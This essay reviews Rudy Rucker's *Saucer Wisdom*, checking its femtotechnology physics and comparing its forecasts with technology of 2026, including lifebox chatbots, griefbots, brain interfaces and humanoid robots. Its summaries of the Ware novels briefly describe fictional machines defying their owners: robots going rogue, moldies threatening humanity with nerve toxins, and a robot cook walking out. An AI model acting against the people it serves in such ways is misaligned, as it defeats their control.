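Rucker briefly dismisses nanotechnology. Harry, an inventor in the year 3001, explains that its founders wanted to build tiny machines, but "Biology has the lock on nanometer-scale fabrication." He compares them to alchemists, who were trying to do chemistry without knowing it. On this view, anyone who edits a cell is already doing nanotechnology. Living cells do build with single molecules, but that doesn't prove that nothing else can. Harry sees little of interest at the next scale down, so he moves on to the nucleus of the atom, which he says is about twenty femtometers in size (a femtometer is 10^-15 meters).

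Harry's plan starts with real physics. A proton contains two up quarks and one down quark, while a neutron contains two down and one up, so changing one quark turns one particle into the other. This happens in some kinds of radioactive decay. Harry proposes to put sixteen hydrogen nuclei together and turn half of the protons into neutrons, which would make oxygen. He says the electrons will "take care of themselves".

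Rucker doesn't mention what happens to the energy. An oxygen atom weighs about 0.8 percent less than sixteen hydrogen atoms, and the missing mass has to come out as energy. Turning one gram of hydrogen into oxygen would release about as much energy as 170 tons of TNT. In the book, an alla always consumes power, which is right for some transmutations, but others would cause explosions.

The alla is mostly invention. It has three short titanium bars of slightly different lengths, set by the irrational numbers √2, ∛3 and ⁵√5, though Harry doesn't say why the lengths matter. "Quark whiskers" grow from the bars and trace the edges of a box. Everything inside the box dissolves into a quark-gluon plasma, a soup of loose quarks, and the alla regroups them according to a recipe that the user sends by uvvy. In an advertisement for the alla, a hiker called Rust uses one to make dinner on a hillside.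 Physicists have made such plasma for an instant by smashing heavy nuclei together, at temperatures above a trillion degrees. But nobody has ever pulled a single quark out of a proton, so the whiskers have no basis in physics.

The first allas have a few hundred recipes for simple substances. Users add more, and the boxes soon take any shape and combine several materials. A kilogram of gold is now worth only as much as a kilogram of dirt and the power needed to convert it. Money survives because a glork costs slightly more to make than it is worth. Six settlers fly to an asteroid with little more than their allas and uvvies, hollow it out, and grow plants and animals from cells scraped from inside their lips. At this stage, though, an alla can't make another alla or a living creature. It also makes watches that don't run and spaghetti that is too smooth.

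Harry's assistant, Joe, wants to copy real food instead of describing it, as one makes a rubbing of a gravestone. Harry treats matter as a pattern of bumps in space, which he could copy by folding space over so that the pattern soaks through. He does this with strange matter, a dense substance that physicists have proposed but never found, which contains strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. He has a black disk of it, made from an asteroid, that is the size of a hockey puck and weighs a billion tons. When Joe reaches for the disk, an extra thumb drops off his hand, and a dandelion thrown at it comes back as two. The process is called 3oxing, and each copy uses up an equal mass of the disk.

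Rucker gives the disk 10^39 quarks, which is roughly right for a billion tons. But Joe says he can feel "a little bit of gravitational attraction" as he reaches out. At a distance of one meter, the disk would pull on him with a force nearly seven times his weight.

The last step makes the disk unnecessary. Lulu Ma, a colleague, discovers that every copy gives off a burst of radiation containing a complete map of the object. She saves these maps and plays them back through her alla, which can now produce living things. She demonstrates this by making a baby boy on a shuffleboard court. Joe asks who will look after him, and Lulu says the original baby's mother has agreed to take him. Joe estimates that a human body contains a yottabyte (10^24 bytes) of information. A body has roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, so that is about one bit per thousand atoms, yet Lulu says her maps are accurate to less than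 the size of a quark.

### Weapons left out

An alla rearranges whatever is inside its box, and Rucker describes nothing to stop someone from drawing that box around another person, though nobody in these chapters tries it. Rust holds his alla over his head like a sword, and blankets fall out of it. Harry turns Joe's ice cream into spinach. Joe squirts water from his mouth and turns it into air. Turning thirty grams of water into air this way would release as much energy as about three hundred tons of TNT.

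Rucker supposed in his notes that femtotechnology would also control "the conversion between mass and energy", but he didn't take the idea as far as a bomb. His environmentalists worry instead that people will use up the Earth as raw material, and the mob that attacks Ang Ou objects to his greed. Frank is pleased to find that this society has no organized police or army, which makes the lack of alla crime even harder to believe.

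Rucker thought of weapons once he was planning a novel that needed them, *Hylozoic*. In his 2007 blog post *Femtotech Weapons*, he reprints Harry's lecture and then says, "I want some cool weapons." One weapon freezes its target until it falls apart, and another heats the target's atoms until they explode. A third sucks in everything along a tube a kilometer long and a meter wide and packs it into a small black coil. The peaceful alla of *Saucer Wisdom* therefore reflects the kind of book Rucker was writing more than his view of what such a device could do.

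### The robots of the Ware novels

Much of this technology also appears in Rucker's four Ware novels, where the machines are far less obedient. In *Software*, as Rucker summarizes the plots in his interviews, people set robots loose on the moon to build copies of themselves, and the robots evolve until they are as intelligent as humans. In *Wetware*, the robots build humans of their own, and people exterminate the robots with a mold that ruins silicon chips. The mold also infects the robots' plastic skins and makes the skins smarter. This produces the moldies of *Freeware* (1997), who are American citizens by 2053. A moldie may also push a tendril up a person's nose and install a "thinking cap" in their head. In *Realware* (2000), aliens give humanity the alla, which humans in *Saucer Wisdom* invent themselves almost a thousand years later.

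Moldies have aims because they reproduce and have to compete for what they need. In his notes, Rucker explains that they work for people because their bodies last only a few years and people own the plastic, so a moldie has to earn enough for a new body or a child. People also make more copies of the servile moldies and kill the rogues. He also imagines a standoff in which the moldies threaten humanity with nerve toxins and humans threaten them with a germ that eats plastic.

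The sluggies of *Saucer Wisdom* are close relatives of the moldies, but they come from a factory, sealed in plastic packs. They have no children to provide for, and a disobedient one can't pass on its habits. This explains their lack of ambition better than Herman's view that machines are junk. The same explanation fits the knifeplants, which reproduce and do escape their owners' control. The book's form also matters, because a novel about robots needs robots who want something, while most of Frank's scenes last only a page or two and the humans supply the conflict.

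Herman's contempt was not Rucker's settled opinion. Rucker says his nonfiction book *Infinity and the Mind* also argues that self-reproducing robots could evolve intelligence. Herman objects to clockwork designed to act like a person. Rucker could agree and still expect intelligent machines to evolve.

Rucker wrote a scene for *Saucer Wisdom*, later cut, in which a machine walks out on its owners. Gaston, a man-shaped lump of piezoplastic, works as a cook in a rich couple's kitchen. He stares at a carrot for a long time, and the aliens let Frank look into his mind. Frank realizes that he would plan the peeling the same way. Gaston then peels the carrot, and peels each one after that twice as fast. When the husband tells him to make lemonade before he finishes the soup and the wife tells him to finish the soup first, Gaston announces, "I'm going to randomize," gives them the finger and leaves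 the house. The scene would have been hard to reconcile with Herman's claim that a machine has no business acting like a person.

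## How do the forecasts compare with technology in 2026?

The timeline in *Saucer Wisdom* starts in 2030, so as of December 2026 none of its dated forecasts is due yet. The fair questions are whether anything already does what Rucker described, whether it works as he supposed, and whether it came before his date. An early arrival is weak evidence of foresight, since Rucker gave little thought to the exact years.

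| Forecast and date | Does anything do this already? | Does it work as the book supposed? | Early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-shows, about 2050 | Yes | Largely | Yes, the first came before the book |
| Lifebox, 2040 | Yes | In part | Yes, by over 20 years |
| Software that understands speech, after 2040 | Yes | No | Yes, by almost 20 years |
| Piezoplastic, 2030 | In part | In part | Only in simple forms |
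| Dragonfly cameras, 2060 | Yes | In part | Yes, by about 50 years |
| Soft processors replace silicon, 2070 | No | No | No |
| Radiotelepathy, 2080 | In experiments | In part | Yes, in a very limited form |
| Custom pets, 2120 | In part | No | Yes, in a limited form |

### Lifeboxes on the market and in the laboratory

In 2016 the journalist James Vlahos learned that his father was dying of lung cancer. Vlahos recorded hours of interviews with him and built a chatbot that answered questions in his father's words. He described this "Dadbot" in 2017 in *Wired*, the magazine whose book division had commissioned *Saucer Wisdom*. He then co-founded HereAfter AI, whose app is very nearly Ned's lifebox. It interviews customers and lets their relatives put questions to the recordings.

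Software that replays recordings can't answer a grandchild's question about something the dead person never mentioned. A language model can infer what the person would probably have said, but it may also make things up. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well this works in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and asked follow-up questions, much as Ned's lifebox does. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. The participants took the survey themselves, and again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

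People repeated about 81 percent of their own answers when asked again, and the models matched about 69 percent, which made the models 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. Models that had only demographic facts about a person, and no interview, scored about 70 percent on the same scale. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites the 85 percent result in support of its own simulated citizens. It also warns that simulated answers can vary less than human ones, and that models can flatten the social groups they imitate. A lifebox with this fault would fill the gaps in Ned's stories with opinions typical of old men from San Jose.

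A copy of a person can also pass a survey more easily than it can convince a family. Brunet's *Identity from the Outside* (2026) distinguishes seeming human from seeming to be one particular person, and says the published evidence for the second comes mostly from questionnaires. He writes that "A stranger, a colleague, and a spouse are different instruments." He also conjectures that a copy will give itself away over time, because a program that someone can reset has less reason to be careful or keep its promises than a person who lives with the consequences. This matters more for Sloane's lifebox, which has to fool his son, than for Ned's, since Billy only wants to hear about a car.

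The way Rucker's lifebox finds its answers has held up fairly well. In his 2005 book on the lifebox, he proposed that software would link a person's stories partly by matching words. One design in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) stores a person's earlier answers and looks up the ones closest to a new question, either by shared words or by similar meaning. It then gives them to a language model with a profile of the person. Rucker's proposal included the lookup but not a model to turn the results into a new answer. A current chatbot would probably also deflect Sis's question about sex, but mainly because its maker had trained it to, regardless of what Ned would have said.

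### Who keeps the dead running

In *Shirley Interview* (spring 2023), Rucker names conversations with dead relatives as one of the "killer lifebox apps" and says he described it in *Saucer Wisdom*. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, two Cambridge researchers, argue against such products in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). In one of their invented examples, a woman makes a chatbot of her grandmother on a free trial. When the trial ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery service in her grandmother's style. The researchers want companies to obtain consent from both the person copied and the user, and to give mourners a dignified way to shut the chatbot down.

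Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023), however, interviewed ten grieving people who had used chatbots, some to simulate the person they had lost, and reported that the chatbots had helped. These ten had chosen to try a chatbot, so their accounts can't show how one would affect a relative who never wanted it. The advertising problem would remain even if every mourner found the conversations comforting.

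Rucker had already written about that problem in his novel *Juicy Ghosts* (2021). *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* (Rucker, 2024) reprints a scene from the book in which a woman named Mary dies and her lifebox wakes up in a plain simulated room owned by a company called Skyhive. The first year is free, but after that, residents who can't pay rent have to do gig work, such as flying dragonfly drones or herding ants, under a license agreement a hundred million words long. Mary then gets a clone of her old body, but her mind stays on Skyhive's servers and controls the clone through a plastic patch on its neck. If Skyhive closed her account, she would presumably lose her body as well.

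Ned's family has no such worry, because his lifebox is a small box they own. *Juicy Ghosts* is closer to the economics of 2026, when the most capable language models run in data centers and somebody has to pay for every answer. Ned's lifebox is a record that children make fun of, whereas Mary in *Juicy Ghosts* gets bored, frightened and angry. Rucker says he added the bodies because a personality comes partly from the senses, "the lusts and hungers and fears".

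### Rucker's lifebox of himself

Rucker first used the word "lifebox" in a 1986 story, "Soft Death", in which a dying man spends a couple of weeks talking to one and has more fun than he has had in years. By 2005 Rucker thought such a product was not many years away, which is another reason not to take 2040 as his serious estimate. He made modest claims for the lifebox, writing that it "doesn't pretend to be an intelligent program", and in a later post he called it "really a kind of chatbot".

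Rucker has built a version of the lifebox for himself, a search engine for his own writings called Rudy's Lifebox. In 2024 he searched it for "lifebox" and found a talk he had posted in 2019, which he recommended to readers as a missing addendum. The tool is useful, but it only does what any website's search box does. Rucker admitted in 2023 that he hadn't done the "ChatGPT-style work" of adding a conversational front end, and hoped that his friend Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, would do it.

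General language models have since come closer to imitating Rucker than his own lifebox does. In 2023 he found ChatGPT's prose "obvious, cheesy, and even lamentable". The following January, in *ChatGPT Writing. "Skinks in Rubber Flight"* (2024), he tried it on a story about a couple and two skinks who turn up in San Francisco. The story seems to be early material for his novel *Sqinks*, which *Cyberpunk pioneer Rudy Rucker is back with "Sqinks"* (Frauenfelder, 2025) describes as a story of AI-like aliens replacing human brains.

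By June 2026 he thought more highly of AI writing. In *New AI * Writer Bots * What is Reality?*, Rucker (2026) says he gave ChatGPT the first half of a chapter of *Sqinks* and asked for the rest in his style. The result had new characters, a twist and a device, and he thought it was "a damn good section". He had put most of his books online partly so that such programs would learn to imitate him. Still, he didn't use the pages. He says he is "still the king" because of his experiences and his living body. But he concedes that a lifebox could supply many of the experiences "fairly easily", which leaves his body as the main advantage.

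Rucker also says in that interview that his lifebox was "akin to the large language model thing", which claims too much. The lifebox of 1999 collects and links one person's memories, but he left vague the software that would make new sentences out of them, which is the part a language model supplies. He admits that he didn't at first understand how hard that part would be. He has a better claim to have predicted the product itself, including the interviews, the questions from grandchildren and the use after a death.

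### Whose context a machine needs

*Saucer Wisdom* says that software can finally understand people once it has access to the speakers' contexts. Language models contradict this forecast most clearly. Schneier on Security's *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) describes how people once had to learn the computer's language and can now simply talk to it. A stranger can type a rambling question full of slang into a chatbot and get a sensible reply without giving it their life story.

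Rucker was right that understanding speech takes an enormous amount of background knowledge, but he was wrong about where it would come from. Language models get it from what millions of other people have written. People mostly talk about things that others have also talked about, so this general knowledge is usually enough. If Billy tells a chatbot that the car won't start, the chatbot can suggest a flat battery without knowing which car he means.

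Personal context helps when the answer depends on who is asking. To give Billy better advice, the chatbot would need to know that his car is an electric Honda. Schneier on Security's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant trained on its owner's beliefs, knowledge and style that could draft emails and even wedding vows. In Park's results, interviews raised the score from about 70 percent to 85 percent, which gives a rough measure of how much this kind of information adds. But the score measures how well a model predicts a person, and a machine can understand people well without being able to predict them.

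### Cameras, brain signals, plastic and pets

Frank sees television split into millions of channels, including "me-shows" that follow one person around the clock. One shows a man watching his car's shadow on the drive home. Rucker was right about the number of channels and right that many would be dull. He was extending something that already existed, since Jennifer Ringley, an American student, had begun broadcasting her room by webcam in April 1996, the year before he started the book. In 2007 Justin Kan strapped a camera to his cap and streamed his life on Justin.tv, which grew into Twitch.

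Rucker's dragonfly cameras are two or three inches long and flap four wings with piezoelectric plastic muscles. In 2008 engineers at Delft University of Technology flew the DelFly Micro, a four-winged flapping craft with a camera that measured ten centimeters across and weighed three grams. Harvard's RoboBee, which made its first controlled flights in 2013 while tethered to a power cable, is smaller and also uses piezoelectric muscles, but they are ceramic rather than plastic. Flapping wings were therefore a sound guess, although mass-market camera drones use propellers. Paparazzi also began using camera drones, as Frank's notes forecast, and in 2015 California extended its privacy law to people who enter the airspace over someone's land to film private activities.

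People have also sent signals between brains without surgery, as Rucker wanted. In the BrainNet experiment, published by Linxing Preston Jiang and colleagues in 2019, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision, and a magnetic coil at the back of a third player's head made that player see a flash of light for "yes". The third player couldn't see where the block would land, yet the groups averaged about 81 percent accuracy. The players sent one bit at a time, far less than Larky and Lucy share when they see through each other's eyes.

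A decoder that reads thoughts from outside the head also has to be fitted to each person. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) recovered the gist of stories that people were hearing in a brain scanner, but only after about sixteen hours of training scans from each person. A decoder trained on other people did barely better than chance. In 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth cut the training to about an hour by matching a new person's brain activity to that of people they had already scanned. This fits Rucker's idea that strangers must exchange something before their signals make sense, though the decoder uses brain scans rather than anecdotes.

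Implants record brain activity in more detail. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) reported on a paralyzed man with 256 electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, a computer turned the signals into text with up to 97 percent of the words correct. Rucker still doesn't want an implant. In a September 2026 talk posted on the same blog page as Rucker and Sterling's *The Bottle Imps* (2026), he says you don't want a chip in your head because it will need upgrades, and imagines being called into the lab to replace version 2.31. He hopes that quantum entanglement, a link between separated particles, might carry thoughts between uvvies, though he says he doesn't "really know" what he's talking about. Entanglement can't carry a message by itself, so this wouldn't work.

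Piezoplastic, forecast for 2030, is the only one of the predictions due soon. Its basic property was already known when the book came out. In 1969 the Japanese physicist Heiichi Kawai found strong piezoelectricity in a plastic called PVDF, which produces a voltage when bent and moves when a voltage is applied. Programming the material is harder. In 2016 Harvard engineers built the Octobot, a soft robot with no battery or silicon chip. Channels of fluid act as its logic circuit, and gas from hydrogen peroxide inflates its arms. It could move its arms for a few minutes, far less than Rucker's forecast of piezoplastic that crawls down a drain and polishes it.

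Custom pets went on sale more than a century before Rucker's date. An American company began selling GloFish, zebrafish with an added gene that makes them fluoresce, in 2003. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced three wolf pups with 20 edits in 14 genes, intended to make them resemble the extinct dire wolf. These companies mostly changed how an animal looks, using genes whose effects biologists already partly understood. In Rucker's book, by contrast, Gene and Jean redesign a bee's hearing by raising a curve on a graph. Dona works more like the companies, designing her dinosaurs, which bite everyone, by choosing their looks.

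### Herman's robot gets up again

Herman's robot gouges a hole in a doorframe and falls downstairs. Real robots still had similar trouble in June 2015, at a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The tasks included opening a door and climbing stairs, and several robots fell over. But the winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-HUBO, finished all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. In 2017 Boston Dynamics filmed its humanoid Atlas doing a backflip. By 2024 carmakers were testing humanoids, and at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot made by Figure placed sheet metal parts into fixtures. Herman's rule that machines have no business acting like people no longer holds, though a factory trial of one job doesn't show how well a robot would work in an unfamiliar house.

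The change is larger in intelligence, which the narrator had asked about. In his diary in 1997, Rucker called intelligent robots "impossible". In June 2026 he said that "The old Turing Imitation Game thing is solved", meaning that a machine can now pass for a person in conversation. These machines could hold a conversation before they could reliably use a body. They run on silicon chips, which in *Saucer Wisdom* are replaced by soft plastic in 2070.

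He was also wrong about the method, at least in part. In 2023 Rucker counted among his successes the prediction that powerful AI would have to evolve, and he described ChatGPT's networks as "artificially-evolved". But developers train a language model by having one network guess the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers slightly after its mistakes, not by breeding many networks and keeping the fittest. By 2026 Rucker was saying that evolution "takes forever" and that this training had worked instead. Walker, who discussed language models with Rucker in a dialogue posted in December 2023, didn't consider the training crude and thought that people program their own brains in much the same way, by watching what happens next.

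Chad trains his plastic slug by example, which is closer to how language models are trained than the robots' evolution is. But he teaches the slug one rule at a time, whereas a language model learns grammar, facts and style together from the same text. Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s. A common remedy is to keep mixing old examples in with the new. Chad would therefore have had to keep returning to his first rule, and the mallet blows that fix each rule in place would have made that harder.
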